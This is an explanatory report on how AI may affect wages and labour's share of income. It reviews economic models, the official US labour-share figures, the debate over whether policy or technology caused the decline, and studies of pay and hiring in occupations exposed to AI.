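| Labour share | Output per hour | Wage |
|---|---|---|
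| 60% | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 43% | 3.72 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 5.01 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 7.94 | 0.79 |

The wage peaks at a labour share of 43%. When the share has fallen to 30%, output has doubled and the wage is back to about its starting level.

Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest in all twelve countries they studied. They find that in the United States, a 1% reduction in the share would raise wages by about 2.4%, and that the decline between 1954 and 2019 contributed about 16% of real wage growth. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

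The estimates are less secure than the theorem, because k depends on the unit of capital. If k is 10 when capital is measured in dollars, it is 0.01 when capital is measured in thousands of dollars. With k that low, a lower labour share would always reduce wages in the simple case. The sensible unit is the amount of capital that can do an hour's human work, but nobody knows how many dollars that is.

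The assumption of competition excludes much of what worries other economists. If labour's share shrinks because firms gain market power or extract rents, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, since output doesn't grow to compensate, as in the basic wage bargain when the worker got less of the surplus. They also warn that a higher average wage can hide losses in some sectors. They add that because a minority owns most capital, a lower labour share increases inequality of income and wealth even if every wage rises.

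### Cheaper goods and new work

Workers would receive some of these gains as lower prices. A household that spends a tenth of its income on services whose price AI halves can buy about 5% more without a raise. The models already count this benefit, because they measure wages by what they can buy. Barr points out that how far prices fall depends on competition.

AI may also create work that nobody does today. Autor and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, report in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. American statistical agencies had no category for web designers before 1990 or for data scientists before 2018. Autor and Thompson think new work raises pay when it demands expertise that few people have yet. More of the same work, or new work that anyone can do, has less effect on pay.

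Korinek and Suh object that a sufficiently capable AI could do new tasks as soon as they appear. Autor and Thompson reject the idea that there is only so much new expertise to master, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy". But this doesn't answer Korinek and Suh's objection, because even if there is always something new to learn, people will earn a living from it only if they can do it more cheaply than machines. Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

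Even if new work is plentiful, the people who lost the old work may not get it. Factory workers whose jobs disappeared rarely became programmers. The 60% also built up over 78 years, longer than a career, so it is a poor guide to how soon a displaced worker could expect to find something better.

### Who becomes more productive

Early experiments with generative AI suggested that the least skilled workers would gain the most. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals short writing assignments. Barr reports that AI cut the time they needed by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Those who had done worst without AI benefited most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond then studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved 15% more issues an hour. Novices and weaker agents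 improved by 30–34%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved at all.

Later results are more mixed, as Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) show in their review of the research in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Among management consultants, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and of the stronger half by 17%. In Kenya, AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well but hurt those who had been doing badly. In field experiments with 4,867 developers, the less experienced gained more from an AI assistant. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers more than 160,000 developers, found gains for experienced programmers and no significant benefit for those early in their careers.

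*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers the explanation that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good. The support assistant, for instance, had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents. AI widens gaps when users have to decide which of its suggestions to trust. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to do this, and so did the consultants when they faced a task beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants who used AI on that task were less likely to find the right answer.

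Most of these studies compare people in the same occupation, who tend to have similar schooling. Cruces and colleagues instead asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem described in an email from their boss. The more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, but only 0.14 higher with it. Participants then answered questions without the assistant. Those who had used it earlier did no worse than those who hadn't, but the more educated group again scored higher, by 0.20 standard deviations. This suggests that AI had done more than write people's answers for them, though it hadn't made the two groups equally skilled.

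These experiments measured performance, and higher performance doesn't guarantee higher pay. Suppose an experienced agent handles 12 calls an hour and a novice 8, and AI lets both handle 12. The novice may earn more because they are now worth more to the company. But the company can also find many more people who can handle 12 calls an hour, so it has less reason to pay extra for experience.

### Losing the expert or the routine part of a job

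Automation can make the remaining work scarcer or more common, depending on which tasks it removes. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two American occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the harder problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost many of their most skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

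| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Average real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |

Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must be able to do every task left in the job. If a job loses its simple tasks, fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Losing the expert tasks opens the job to more people, so pay falls even as employment grows. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets used to set them apart from other drivers.

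The researchers tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of job descriptions, assuming that rare, specialised words indicate expert work. Where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation between 1980 and 2018, pay rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. They acknowledge that employment may also have fallen because more productive workers met the demand for what the occupation produces. Part of the rise in average pay could come from the least expert workers leaving, which would increase the average even if no individual worker's pay went up.

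The same AI tool can therefore help one worker and hurt another. Writing basic code is a chore for senior software engineers but the main skill of junior ones. Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise senior engineers' pay and lower entry-level pay, perhaps while more people enter the field. The effect can also reverse over time. Inventory software took much of the thinking out of warehouse work at Amazon, and robots that do the lifting could now reduce the number of jobs but make those that remain more technical and better paid.

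In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimate how AI could affect wages. In their model, AI automates some tasks, speeds up others and simplifies others so that less skilled people can do them. With moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, while automation and faster work account for most of the rise in average wages. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose pay falls furthest behind, as happened to inventory clerks.

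The 28% gain depends on everyone adopting AI. Adoption has a cost, which current usage suggests is highest for less skilled workers. When Althoff and Reichardt include that cost, the average gain shrinks to 0.3%, although the pay ratio still falls by 15%. They also assume perfect competition among employers, so nobody in the model loses pay because an employer threatens to automate their job. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, also find that low earners gain more than high earners. But they estimate that, on average, moderate exposure to AI helps workers and high exposure harms them, with large differences between people in the same occupation.

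### How an average can hide the losers

A simple version of Jackson and Kanik's model, with two types of worker, shows how misleading an average can be. AI can do everything that replaceable workers do in making ordinary goods. Engineers are needed both to make goods and to build AI. The model has no income from capital, so labour's share of income is always 100%.

The table assumes that the types are equal in number and equally important in making goods and in building AI. The first row shows the point at which firms start to use AI, with wages set to 100.

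| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | Engineer's wage | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 150 | 108 |
| 1.7 | 58 | 173 | 115 |
| 5.2 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

When AI becomes 50% more productive, the average wage rises by 8%, but half the workforce loses a third of its pay. Replaceable workers' wages fall with the price of AI until the third row, where AI has completely replaced them in making goods and they all help to build AI instead. From then on, everyone's pay grows at the same rate. But replaceable workers get back to their starting wage of 100 only when AI is more than five times as productive as at the start, and by then engineers earn three times as much as they do. If replaceable workers had no role in building AI, their wages would keep falling.

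Retraining replaceable workers as engineers would help those who switched. It wouldn't narrow the pay gap between the two jobs while AI was replacing workers, because more engineers would make AI cheaper and so lower replaceable workers' pay as well as engineers'. A tax on engineers could compensate replaceable workers. In the second row, a 22% tax would bring their pay back to 100 and leave engineers with 117. Jackson and Kanik assume the tax wouldn't make anyone work less, so its real cost would probably be higher. They show that everyone can gain, but engineers would have to agree to the tax or be outvoted.

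### Better paid but easier to do without

Workers could earn more and still lose political influence. Autor and Thompson argue that people who work can make claims on the state partly because others see them as contributing. They fear that if labour's share of income fell steeply over the next decade or two, democracies could fail "even while human work remains".

Wabenga Yango's formula shows how workers' pay could rise while their bargaining power falls. Suppose the amount of AI grew about 240-fold while hours, physical capital and the elasticity of 2 stayed the same. Output would be more than six times as high and wages would rise by 60%, but labour's share would fall from 53% to 13%. A general strike would cut output by 26%, compared with 88% before the growth in AI.

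Losing a quarter of output would still be a disaster for any country, so workers in this example keep far more leverage than their 13% share of income suggests. This is because AI remains an imperfect substitute for them, unlike in Restrepo's model, where a strike can reduce income by no more than labour's share.

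## Institutions or technology: why workers' share of US income is at a record low

Labour's share of American income began to fall around 2001, long before generative AI, and economists still disagree about the cause. If machines caused most of the fall, AI will probably reduce the share further. But if the cause was weak unions and a neglected minimum wage, governments could protect workers by strengthening unions and raising the minimum wage, while still letting AI spread.

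### The case for blaming policy

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) set out the Economic Policy Institute's position in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They think AI, like most earlier technology, is unlikely to threaten American workers' pay or jobs and could raise their living standards. They blame political decisions that strengthened employers for how badly workers have done since 1979. Governments failed to protect workers' right to organise from hostile employers, left the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods while prices rose, and tolerated high unemployment. In their view, blaming technology helps the people who made these decisions avoid responsibility.

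In the basic wage bargain, weaker unions reduce β and high unemployment reduces b. A minimum wage limits how low pay can go even when both are low.

Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth accelerated sharply. Unemployment fell low enough to give most workers healthy raises, whereas they should have suffered if technology were the problem. They also found waves of public anxiety about technology in the early 1980s, the early 2000s and the 2010s, but none in the later 1990s.

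They also describe hiring software that, in the mid-2010s, automatically rejected people who had been out of work for six months. Some reformers wanted to ban this screening, but there were too few jobs, so a ban would have helped one unemployed person at the expense of another. When overall unemployment fell, long-term unemployment fell even faster.

Much of the dispute stems from different assumptions about how employers set pay. Economists who blame technology usually assume that labour markets are competitive, so pay reflects supply and demand. If graduates' relative pay rises even as their numbers grow, these economists infer that demand for graduates has risen and attribute the increase to computers. Bivens and Zipperer object that there is very little direct evidence of such changes in demand, and that weaker unions could produce the same figures if employers have power over pay. Acemoglu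 and Restrepo's estimates for 1980 to 2016 partly answer this objection, because they link workers' losses to the robots and software that each industry used.

Bivens and Zipperer accept that employers with more bargaining power than their workers can use new technology to take more of what a firm produces. They also concede that AI could be an exception to their account, though they saw no evidence of this in 2024.

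Stansbury and Summers (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* by comparing three kinds of power. What they call "worker power" is workers' ability to claim part of a firm's profits as higher pay, which corresponds to β. Monopoly power lets a firm overcharge its customers, and monopsony power lets it underpay workers who have few other employers to choose from. A shift in any of the three could move income from workers to owners. In a shorter account, *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, they attribute the loss of worker power to weaker private-sector unions, a lower real minimum wage, shareholder activism and "ruthless" management.

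Using data on individuals, industries and states, Stansbury and Summers find that reduced worker power was associated with lower pay, higher profit shares and a lower NAIRU, the lowest unemployment rate that doesn't push up inflation. The lower NAIRU is the most useful result for telling the explanations apart. Workers who are hard to replace can win raises even when many other people are unemployed, so it takes more unemployment to restrain inflation. If they lose that power, unemployment can fall further before inflation rises. Stansbury and Summers argue that reduced worker power explains both the lower NAIRU and the fall in labour's share better than greater market power does.

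The direction of cause is less certain. Automation and imports closed many unionised factories, which may be part of why unions weakened. If so, comparisons between industries or states would attribute to union decline some of the fall in workers' share of income that automation caused.

### The official figures

The most widely quoted measure of the labour share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and covers private business outside farming, about 76% of the economy. The table's 1960 peak comes from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and its averages come from S&P Global (2026). The figures for 2000 and the first half of 2026 come from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

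| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (peak) | 66.2% |
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| 1990s, average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since the start of 2020, average | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026, as first published | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026, preliminary | 53.0% |

The small rise between the last two rows is not evidence of a recovery, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics described 53.0% as the record low. It had meanwhile revised its estimates back to 2021 to match new national accounts, so the second-quarter figure must now be at least 53.0%. Estimates for early 2026 also vary, and CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026) gave 54.1%. Changes of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little, unlike the fall of almost 11 points since 2000.

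Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the growth rate of labour's share is roughly hourly pay growth minus inflation and productivity growth. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits grew 1.0% after inflation, and output per hour grew 2.1%. The formula implies that labour's share fell by about 1.1%, or 0.6 of a percentage point.

This is approximate, because the formula requires the prices of what firms sell, while the 1.0% reflects the prices of what households buy. Firms' labour costs per unit of output rose 2.4% over the year. Labour's share falls whenever firms raise their prices faster than these costs rise, even without any automation.

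### Why another measure stands at 49.6%

Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that the share is below half.

Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government, charities, farms and housing. It includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which lowers the percentage because no one earns a wage from it. Government and charities raise the percentage because they make little or no profit. The 49.6% also leaves out the self-employed, whereas the Bureau adds an estimate of what their work is worth, based on employees' hourly pay.

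An invented economy with a total income of 100 shows how much such choices matter. Employees get 50, and self-employed people get 8, of which 6 is for their work. Depreciation, the wear and ageing of buildings and equipment, accounts for 17. Taxes on production, such as sales tax, account for 7, and the other 18 is profit, interest and rent.

| Counted as pay | Counted as income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
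| Employees' pay | Everything | 50% |
| Employees' pay and self-employed work | Everything | 56% |
| Employees' pay and self-employed work | Everything except production taxes | 60% |
| Employees' pay and self-employed work | Everything except production taxes and depreciation | 74% |

The published figures vary in the same way. Haver Analytics, which excludes production taxes, puts labour's share at 69% in 2000 and 61% in 2022. At the low end, ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* discusses a chart where wages are only 41.2% of gross domestic product because the chart leaves out benefits.

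The definition of labour's share also affects its measured trend. Suppose that in the invented economy labour's income falls from 56 to 54 while depreciation rises from 17 to 19. Labour's share of all income falls by 2 points, but its share of income after depreciation falls by less than 1, from 67.5% to 66.7%. Owners gain little because they have to spend the extra money on replacing equipment. As firms buy more software and servers, which age faster than buildings, the usual measures will increasingly overstate what owners gain, though not what workers lose.

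The income of business owners causes the largest known distortion. A doctor who earns 400 from her own practice might take it all as salary, or take 150 as salary and 250 as profit. Her work is the same, but in the second case the statistics count 250 less as labour income. American tax law has encouraged this relabelling since 1986 by favouring pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed only on the owners' personal returns. The tax authorities require owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over* points out that this standard is loose.

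In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, the economists Matt Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated the effect by reassigning businesses to the legal form they would have had before the 1986 reform. This removes a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labour share between 1978 and 2017. Bernstein notes that most of the relabelled pay is in fields like finance, health care and professional services. The correction raises labour's measured share by adding the income of well-off owners, so it is little reassurance for everyone else.

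The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that labor's share of income has fallen since the pandemic under a range of definitions, so measurement doesn't explain the whole decline.

### The gap between productivity and typical pay

Labour's share of income includes chief executives' salaries as well as cleaners' wages, so typical workers' pay can fall far behind productivity while labour's share hardly changes.

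Suppose output per hour doubles from 100 to 200 and labour's share falls from 60% to 55%. Average pay rises from 60 to 110, or by 83%. If the worker in the middle of the pay scale goes from earning 90% of the average to 70%, that worker's pay rises from 54 to 77, or by 43%. If consumer prices also rise 10% more than the prices of what firms produce, that worker's pay buys only 30% more than before. The fall in labour's share accounts for just a small part of the gap between this 30% and the 100% growth in productivity.

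Bivens and Zipperer focus mainly on this wider gap. They report that since the late 1970s, only the best-paid tenth of American workers have seen their pay grow nearly as fast as productivity. Weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage are plausible causes, since both matter more to ordinary workers than to executives.

These policies explain the timing of the fall in labour's share less well. Unions shrank rapidly in the 1980s, yet the share fell only slightly, from an average of 62.4% in that decade to 61.7% in the next. Low unemployment in the late 1990s may have hidden the damage for a while. That would fit the Economic Policy Institute's account, as does the share's rise to 63.9% by early 2000.

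The 2020s are harder for that account to explain, because labour's share has fallen to a record low while unemployment has also been low. Bernstein used to recommend full employment as a way to raise the share, and now considers it necessary but not sufficient. Bivens and Zipperer could reply that unions are still weak and the minimum wage is still low, so full employment is the only one of their three remedies that has been tried.

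### Explanations that add up to more than the whole

Grossman and Oberfield (2021) reviewed the research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and concluded that the published explanations together account for the decline "many times over". For example, Leduc and Liu attribute about half of the fall between 2000 and 2018 to automation. The relabelling of owners' pay accounts for a third of the corporate decline up to 2017. Byunghee Choi and Choongryul Yang attribute 45% of the fall between the late 1990s and 2019 to a decline in hiring and firing. These three estimates add up to 128%, without counting unions, imports or dominant companies. They cover different years and measures, so the sum has no exact meaning, but the three factors can't all be independent causes of the same fall.

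People can blame institutions for opposite reasons. *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, uses Choi and Yang's result to argue that government policy bears much of the blame. It says the costs of employment regulation and health insurance made firms slower to hire and fire.

Part of the excess comes from comparing industries or firms, a method whose pitfalls Grossman and Oberfield emphasise. Such comparisons can show that labour's share fell further in industries with more robots, but not how robots affected the whole economy. If robots make goods cheaper, households may spend the savings on services such as nursing, where most of the income goes to workers. That spending would offset some of the loss in manufacturing, so labour's share of national income would fall by less.

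Each explanation also implies that something else should have happened.

| Main cause | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Automation | Productivity rises, and labour's share falls most where firms adopt the most technology |
| Market power over customers | Prices rise relative to costs without a matching gain in productivity |
| "Superstar" firms | Sales move to large firms with low labour shares, while the typical firm's share changes little |
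| Weaker worker power | Profits grow at the expense of pay, and low unemployment causes less inflation |
| Globalisation | The fall is largest in industries that compete with imports |

Globalisation fits the early years best. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just as labour's share began its long decline. But the Boston Fed finds that the fall since the pandemic has occurred across many industries, which imports can't easily explain.

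The Boston Fed economists Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei also compared technology with market power as causes of the recent fall in workers' share of income. They found a role for technology and only limited evidence that market power had grown independently of it. However, technology could have given some firms more market power, for example if only the largest can afford to develop the best software.

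The profits of American companies suggest that market power still deserves attention. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist quoted by Phillips, found that the return on capital outside finance has been unusually high since the pandemic. In a competitive market, high returns should attract investment until they fall. They could stay high because rivals can't break in, or because investment hasn't yet caught up with a new technology, so Feroli's finding is consistent with both market power and automation.

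Under the superstar explanation, labour's share can fall even if no company treats its workers worse. If one firm pays workers 70% of its income and another of equal size pays 40%, labour's share is 55% overall. If the second firm grows to 70% of the market, labour's share falls to 49%, even though each firm still pays workers the same percentage of its income.

The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) tested for a similar shift among 14 broad sectors. Between 2019 and 2024, shifts of business between sectors, such as from health care to manufacturing, contributed almost nothing to the fall in wages and salaries as a share of output. The fall happened within sectors, as it did after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. This doesn't rule out the superstar explanation, because business that moves from one retailer to another stays within the retail sector.

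### How technology and bargaining power work together

In *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) argue that technology, globalisation and market concentration reduce labour's share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. They measure this power by the cost of losing a job, reasoning that workers with more to lose ask for less.

That measure works better for some causes of lost worker power than for others. In the basic wage bargain, losing the job costs the worker w − b, or 30 at the starting point. If the outside option falls from 40 to 20, the wage drops to 60 and the cost rises to 40, as the researchers would expect. But if a weaker union reduces β to 0.3, the wage drops to 58 and the cost falls to 18, which would wrongly indicate that workers had gained power.

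Traina finds a more direct link in American manufacturing plants. In 1972, pay was close to what an extra worker's output was worth to the plant, but by 2014 it was about half that. The value of that output had started growing faster, while wages kept growing at their old pace. The gap was strongly associated with information technology and with indirect signs of automation, but the evidence linking it to a lack of competing employers was mixed. Judging by these results, technology helped employers keep more of what workers produced, much as Bivens and Zipperer say can happen when power is unbalanced.

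Both sides can be partly right, as the bargaining example with automation shows. Technology limited the wage to between 40 and 80, and bargaining power determined where in that range it settled. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.8, perhaps through a stronger union, would lift the wage from 60 to 72.

However, that range narrows as software improves. The late 1990s show that policy can protect workers while technology advances, but the machines of that time could replace far fewer workers. Stronger unions and low unemployment may help workers less as AI gets better at their jobs, though they could still help where AI remains a poor substitute.

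### How much of the fall AI could explain

Most of the decline came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to about 56% in 2018, so almost 8 of the 11 points had been lost four years before the release of ChatGPT. Even if AI had caused all of the decline since then, it would account for little more than a quarter of the total.

Its true contribution is probably much smaller. The New York Fed found that changes in labour's share after the pandemic resembled those in recoveries before 2000, when the share rose during a recession, fell as the economy recovered and rose again late in the expansion. If that pattern holds, the share could still rebound. But it never recovered much after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and the official figure has fallen further since the New York Fed published its analysis in June.

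Inflation explains some of the latest drop. Oil prices rose in the spring and summer of 2026, and real hourly pay and benefits fell at an annual rate of 1.9% in the second quarter before growing again in the third. But according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr said in a speech at Yale on 12 November that labour's share had fallen faster since the pandemic, and especially steeply over the past year. He also said that changes in how statisticians divide income explained only part of the trend. The renewed fall needs explaining because labour's share was stable for most of the 2010s. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* took that stability as a sign that some of the older causes had largely run their course.

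If AI were already replacing much human work, productivity should be growing unusually fast. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Labour's share stayed fairly stable for about fifty years after the war while productivity grew at that pace. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains largely predate the AI boom. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes them instead to a decade of ordinary automation, to investment, and to firms cutting back on hiring after overhiring in the pandemic.

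Normal productivity growth doesn't entirely rule out AI as a cause of the decline in labour's share. If employers use the threat of automation to hold down pay, that share falls but productivity doesn't rise. Building data centres could also reduce the share without replacing any workers, because the centres employ few people and most of their income goes to the owners. Net imports of the large computers used for AI rose from roughly $50 billion in 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. The New York Fed's comparison of sectors stops in 2024, too early to capture most of that boom.

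In November, Barr still saw little displacement of workers by AI, according to IANS's *US* (2026), and saw signs that it was making some workers more productive and creating new occupations. He attributed the past decline in labour's share mainly to technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. AI could intensify all three. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he expected small businesses to benefit if competition made AI cheap and widely available. If a handful of companies dominated it, more income would go to their owners and labour's share would keep falling. Daco thinks the share could fall below 50%.

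### Whether the fall is peculiarly American

Comparing the US with other rich countries is a rough test, because their firms bought similar computers and robots and their consumers bought the same Chinese goods. If technology and trade alone determined labour's share, it should have fallen about as much in those countries as in the US.

The Boston Fed reports that labour's share has declined noticeably in both developed and developing economies in recent decades, which suggests common causes. But between 1995 and 2021, while it was falling in the United States, it rose slightly in the eleven other industrialised countries that Autor and Kausik examined. Both findings can be true, since they cover different countries and periods. The treatment of housing and self-employment also affects international comparisons as much as it affects American figures.

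A larger fall in workers' share of income in the United States than in Europe would support the institutional view, because many European countries kept stronger unions. Byambasuren's finding that robots widened wage markdowns for routine workers in East Germany only where union coverage was low also supports this view. But the United States also has most of the world's largest technology companies, and part of what they earn from foreign customers counts as American profit. Superstar firms could therefore produce the same difference between countries even if workers' power did not differ.

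Distinguishing these explanations requires data on individual firms in several countries and on how their workers bargain. *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share* (2025) uses millions of firm records from France, Germany, Hungary, Sweden and South Korea to compare the roles of technology, intangible assets, market power and globalisation. Workers' bargaining power is not among the explanations it compares. The study also measures technology by spending on research and development, which captures what firms invent better than which machines they buy. A company that replaced half its clerks with software from another firm might not appear to have adopted any technology.

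## Is pay falling behind in jobs exposed to AI?

Comparing pay between occupations reveals more about AI's effect than labour's share of national income, which depends on too many other things. If AI is holding down pay, wages should have grown more slowly in exposed occupations than in others since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a lag economists call wage compression. An occupation is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks or if people already use AI for them.

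Most of the studies compare pay growth in exposed and less exposed occupations, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose real pay grew by 1% a year in all occupations until 2022, then over the next three years by a total of 2% in exposed occupations and 6% in the others. The estimated effect of AI would be a loss of 4 percentage points, even though pay rose in both groups. The method assumes that pay in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, and it misses any effect AI has on all occupations equally.

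### Lower pay without an obvious loss of jobs

Azar and colleagues, who found that Americans in exposed jobs now change employers less often, also found that pay in those jobs has fallen behind. They used the government's annual survey of pay by occupation, one of their two sources, to follow 431 occupations in knowledge-intensive industries from 2018 to 2025. They compared occupations within the same industry and adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home. By 2025, median real hourly pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to one at the 10th percentile. They detected no change in employment.

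Their other source is Revelio, which compiled the online profiles behind their findings on job changes and also collects job adverts. By June 2026, the same difference in exposure was associated with 8.7% lower pay in adverts and 10.8% lower starting pay. New recruits' pay should change first, because employers adjust the wages of existing staff slowly. But in the government survey the gap narrowed from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, while the gap in starting pay kept growing.

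Starting pay fell most in junior positions. By 2026, it was down about 7.5% in those positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no statistically significant fall in senior ones. Junior staff over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, so rank mattered more than age.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The government survey estimate averages 4.6% over 2023 to 2025. It drops to about 1.3% without the statistical weights that make exposed and less exposed occupations more comparable, and rises to about 6.8% with different weights. Revelio estimates many starting wages with a model instead of observing them, though the fall in advertised pay doesn't depend on that model.

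An earlier version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), reported that starting pay had fallen 6.3% for junior workers and 5.9% for mid-level workers, while senior pay held steady or rose. Both versions use Revelio's records of American workers, so the earlier one isn't independent confirmation. The main difference is that the earlier version compared whole firms, setting the fifth with the least exposed workforces against the rest. It found that exposed firms had begun recruiting less educated people for junior and mid-level jobs, which could account for some of the fall in starting pay. However, adjusting for new recruits' education, experience and demographic background hardly changed the result in the 2026 version.

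Edlich and Slok (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They used the same government pay survey as Azar and colleagues, so the evidence overlaps, but they measured exposure by what people do with AI. An occupation counts as highly exposed if people have used Anthropic's Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. About 5.8 million Americans work in such occupations. In data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, real pay in the highly exposed ones fell behind by an average of 6.7% from 2023 onwards. Edlich and Slok describe this as slower growth, but they calculated it from the level of pay, so it is not an annual loss.

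The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. It was smaller and less certain in the middle two quarters, and the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. Service occupations had a gap of 24.3%, but Edlich and Slok warn that this figure is based on few observations.

They conclude that firms are benefiting from AI through "wage compression rather than workforce reduction", but their employment results are too imprecise to show that firms aren't cutting jobs. The central estimate is a 6% fall in employment in exposed occupations, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. Exposed occupations lost about 41% of their jobs relative to others in the second-lowest quarter of the pay scale, and about 27% in services. Both losses are statistically significant, but they are so large that they may reflect a handful of unusual occupations.

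### Payroll records that show less hiring instead

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found almost the reverse: fewer jobs for young people and hardly any change in pay. The three Stanford economists analysed records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

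The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed jobs (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

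The fall in employment came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them. It was concentrated in occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

Real base pay grew at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Because an average could hide a fall in one group's pay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay had no obvious connection with exposure among young new hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones.

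This conflicts with the 10.8% fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues found. Payroll records are better evidence in one respect, because they contain what firms actually pay. But base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips. If a worker earns 80 in salary and 20 in bonus, halving the bonus cuts total pay by 10% but leaves base pay unchanged. The samples also differ. ADP's includes many manufacturers and large firms, whereas Azar and colleagues studied only knowledge-intensive industries and found the largest losses in the information sector.

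The employment result also has weaknesses. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may hurt them because it is good at what universities teach. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

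Young people's employment in exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 it was back to roughly its pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs. The later decline therefore went well beyond reversing the boom.

### A British gap that opened before ChatGPT

In Britain, pay in exposed jobs began to lag too early for generative AI to have started the trend. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, studied 412 occupations. According to TechRound, it found that pay had grown more slowly in the more exposed ones since 2019, about three years before ChatGPT was released. Serôdio, who wrote the report, adds in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* that the decline came before AI systems suitable for business use.

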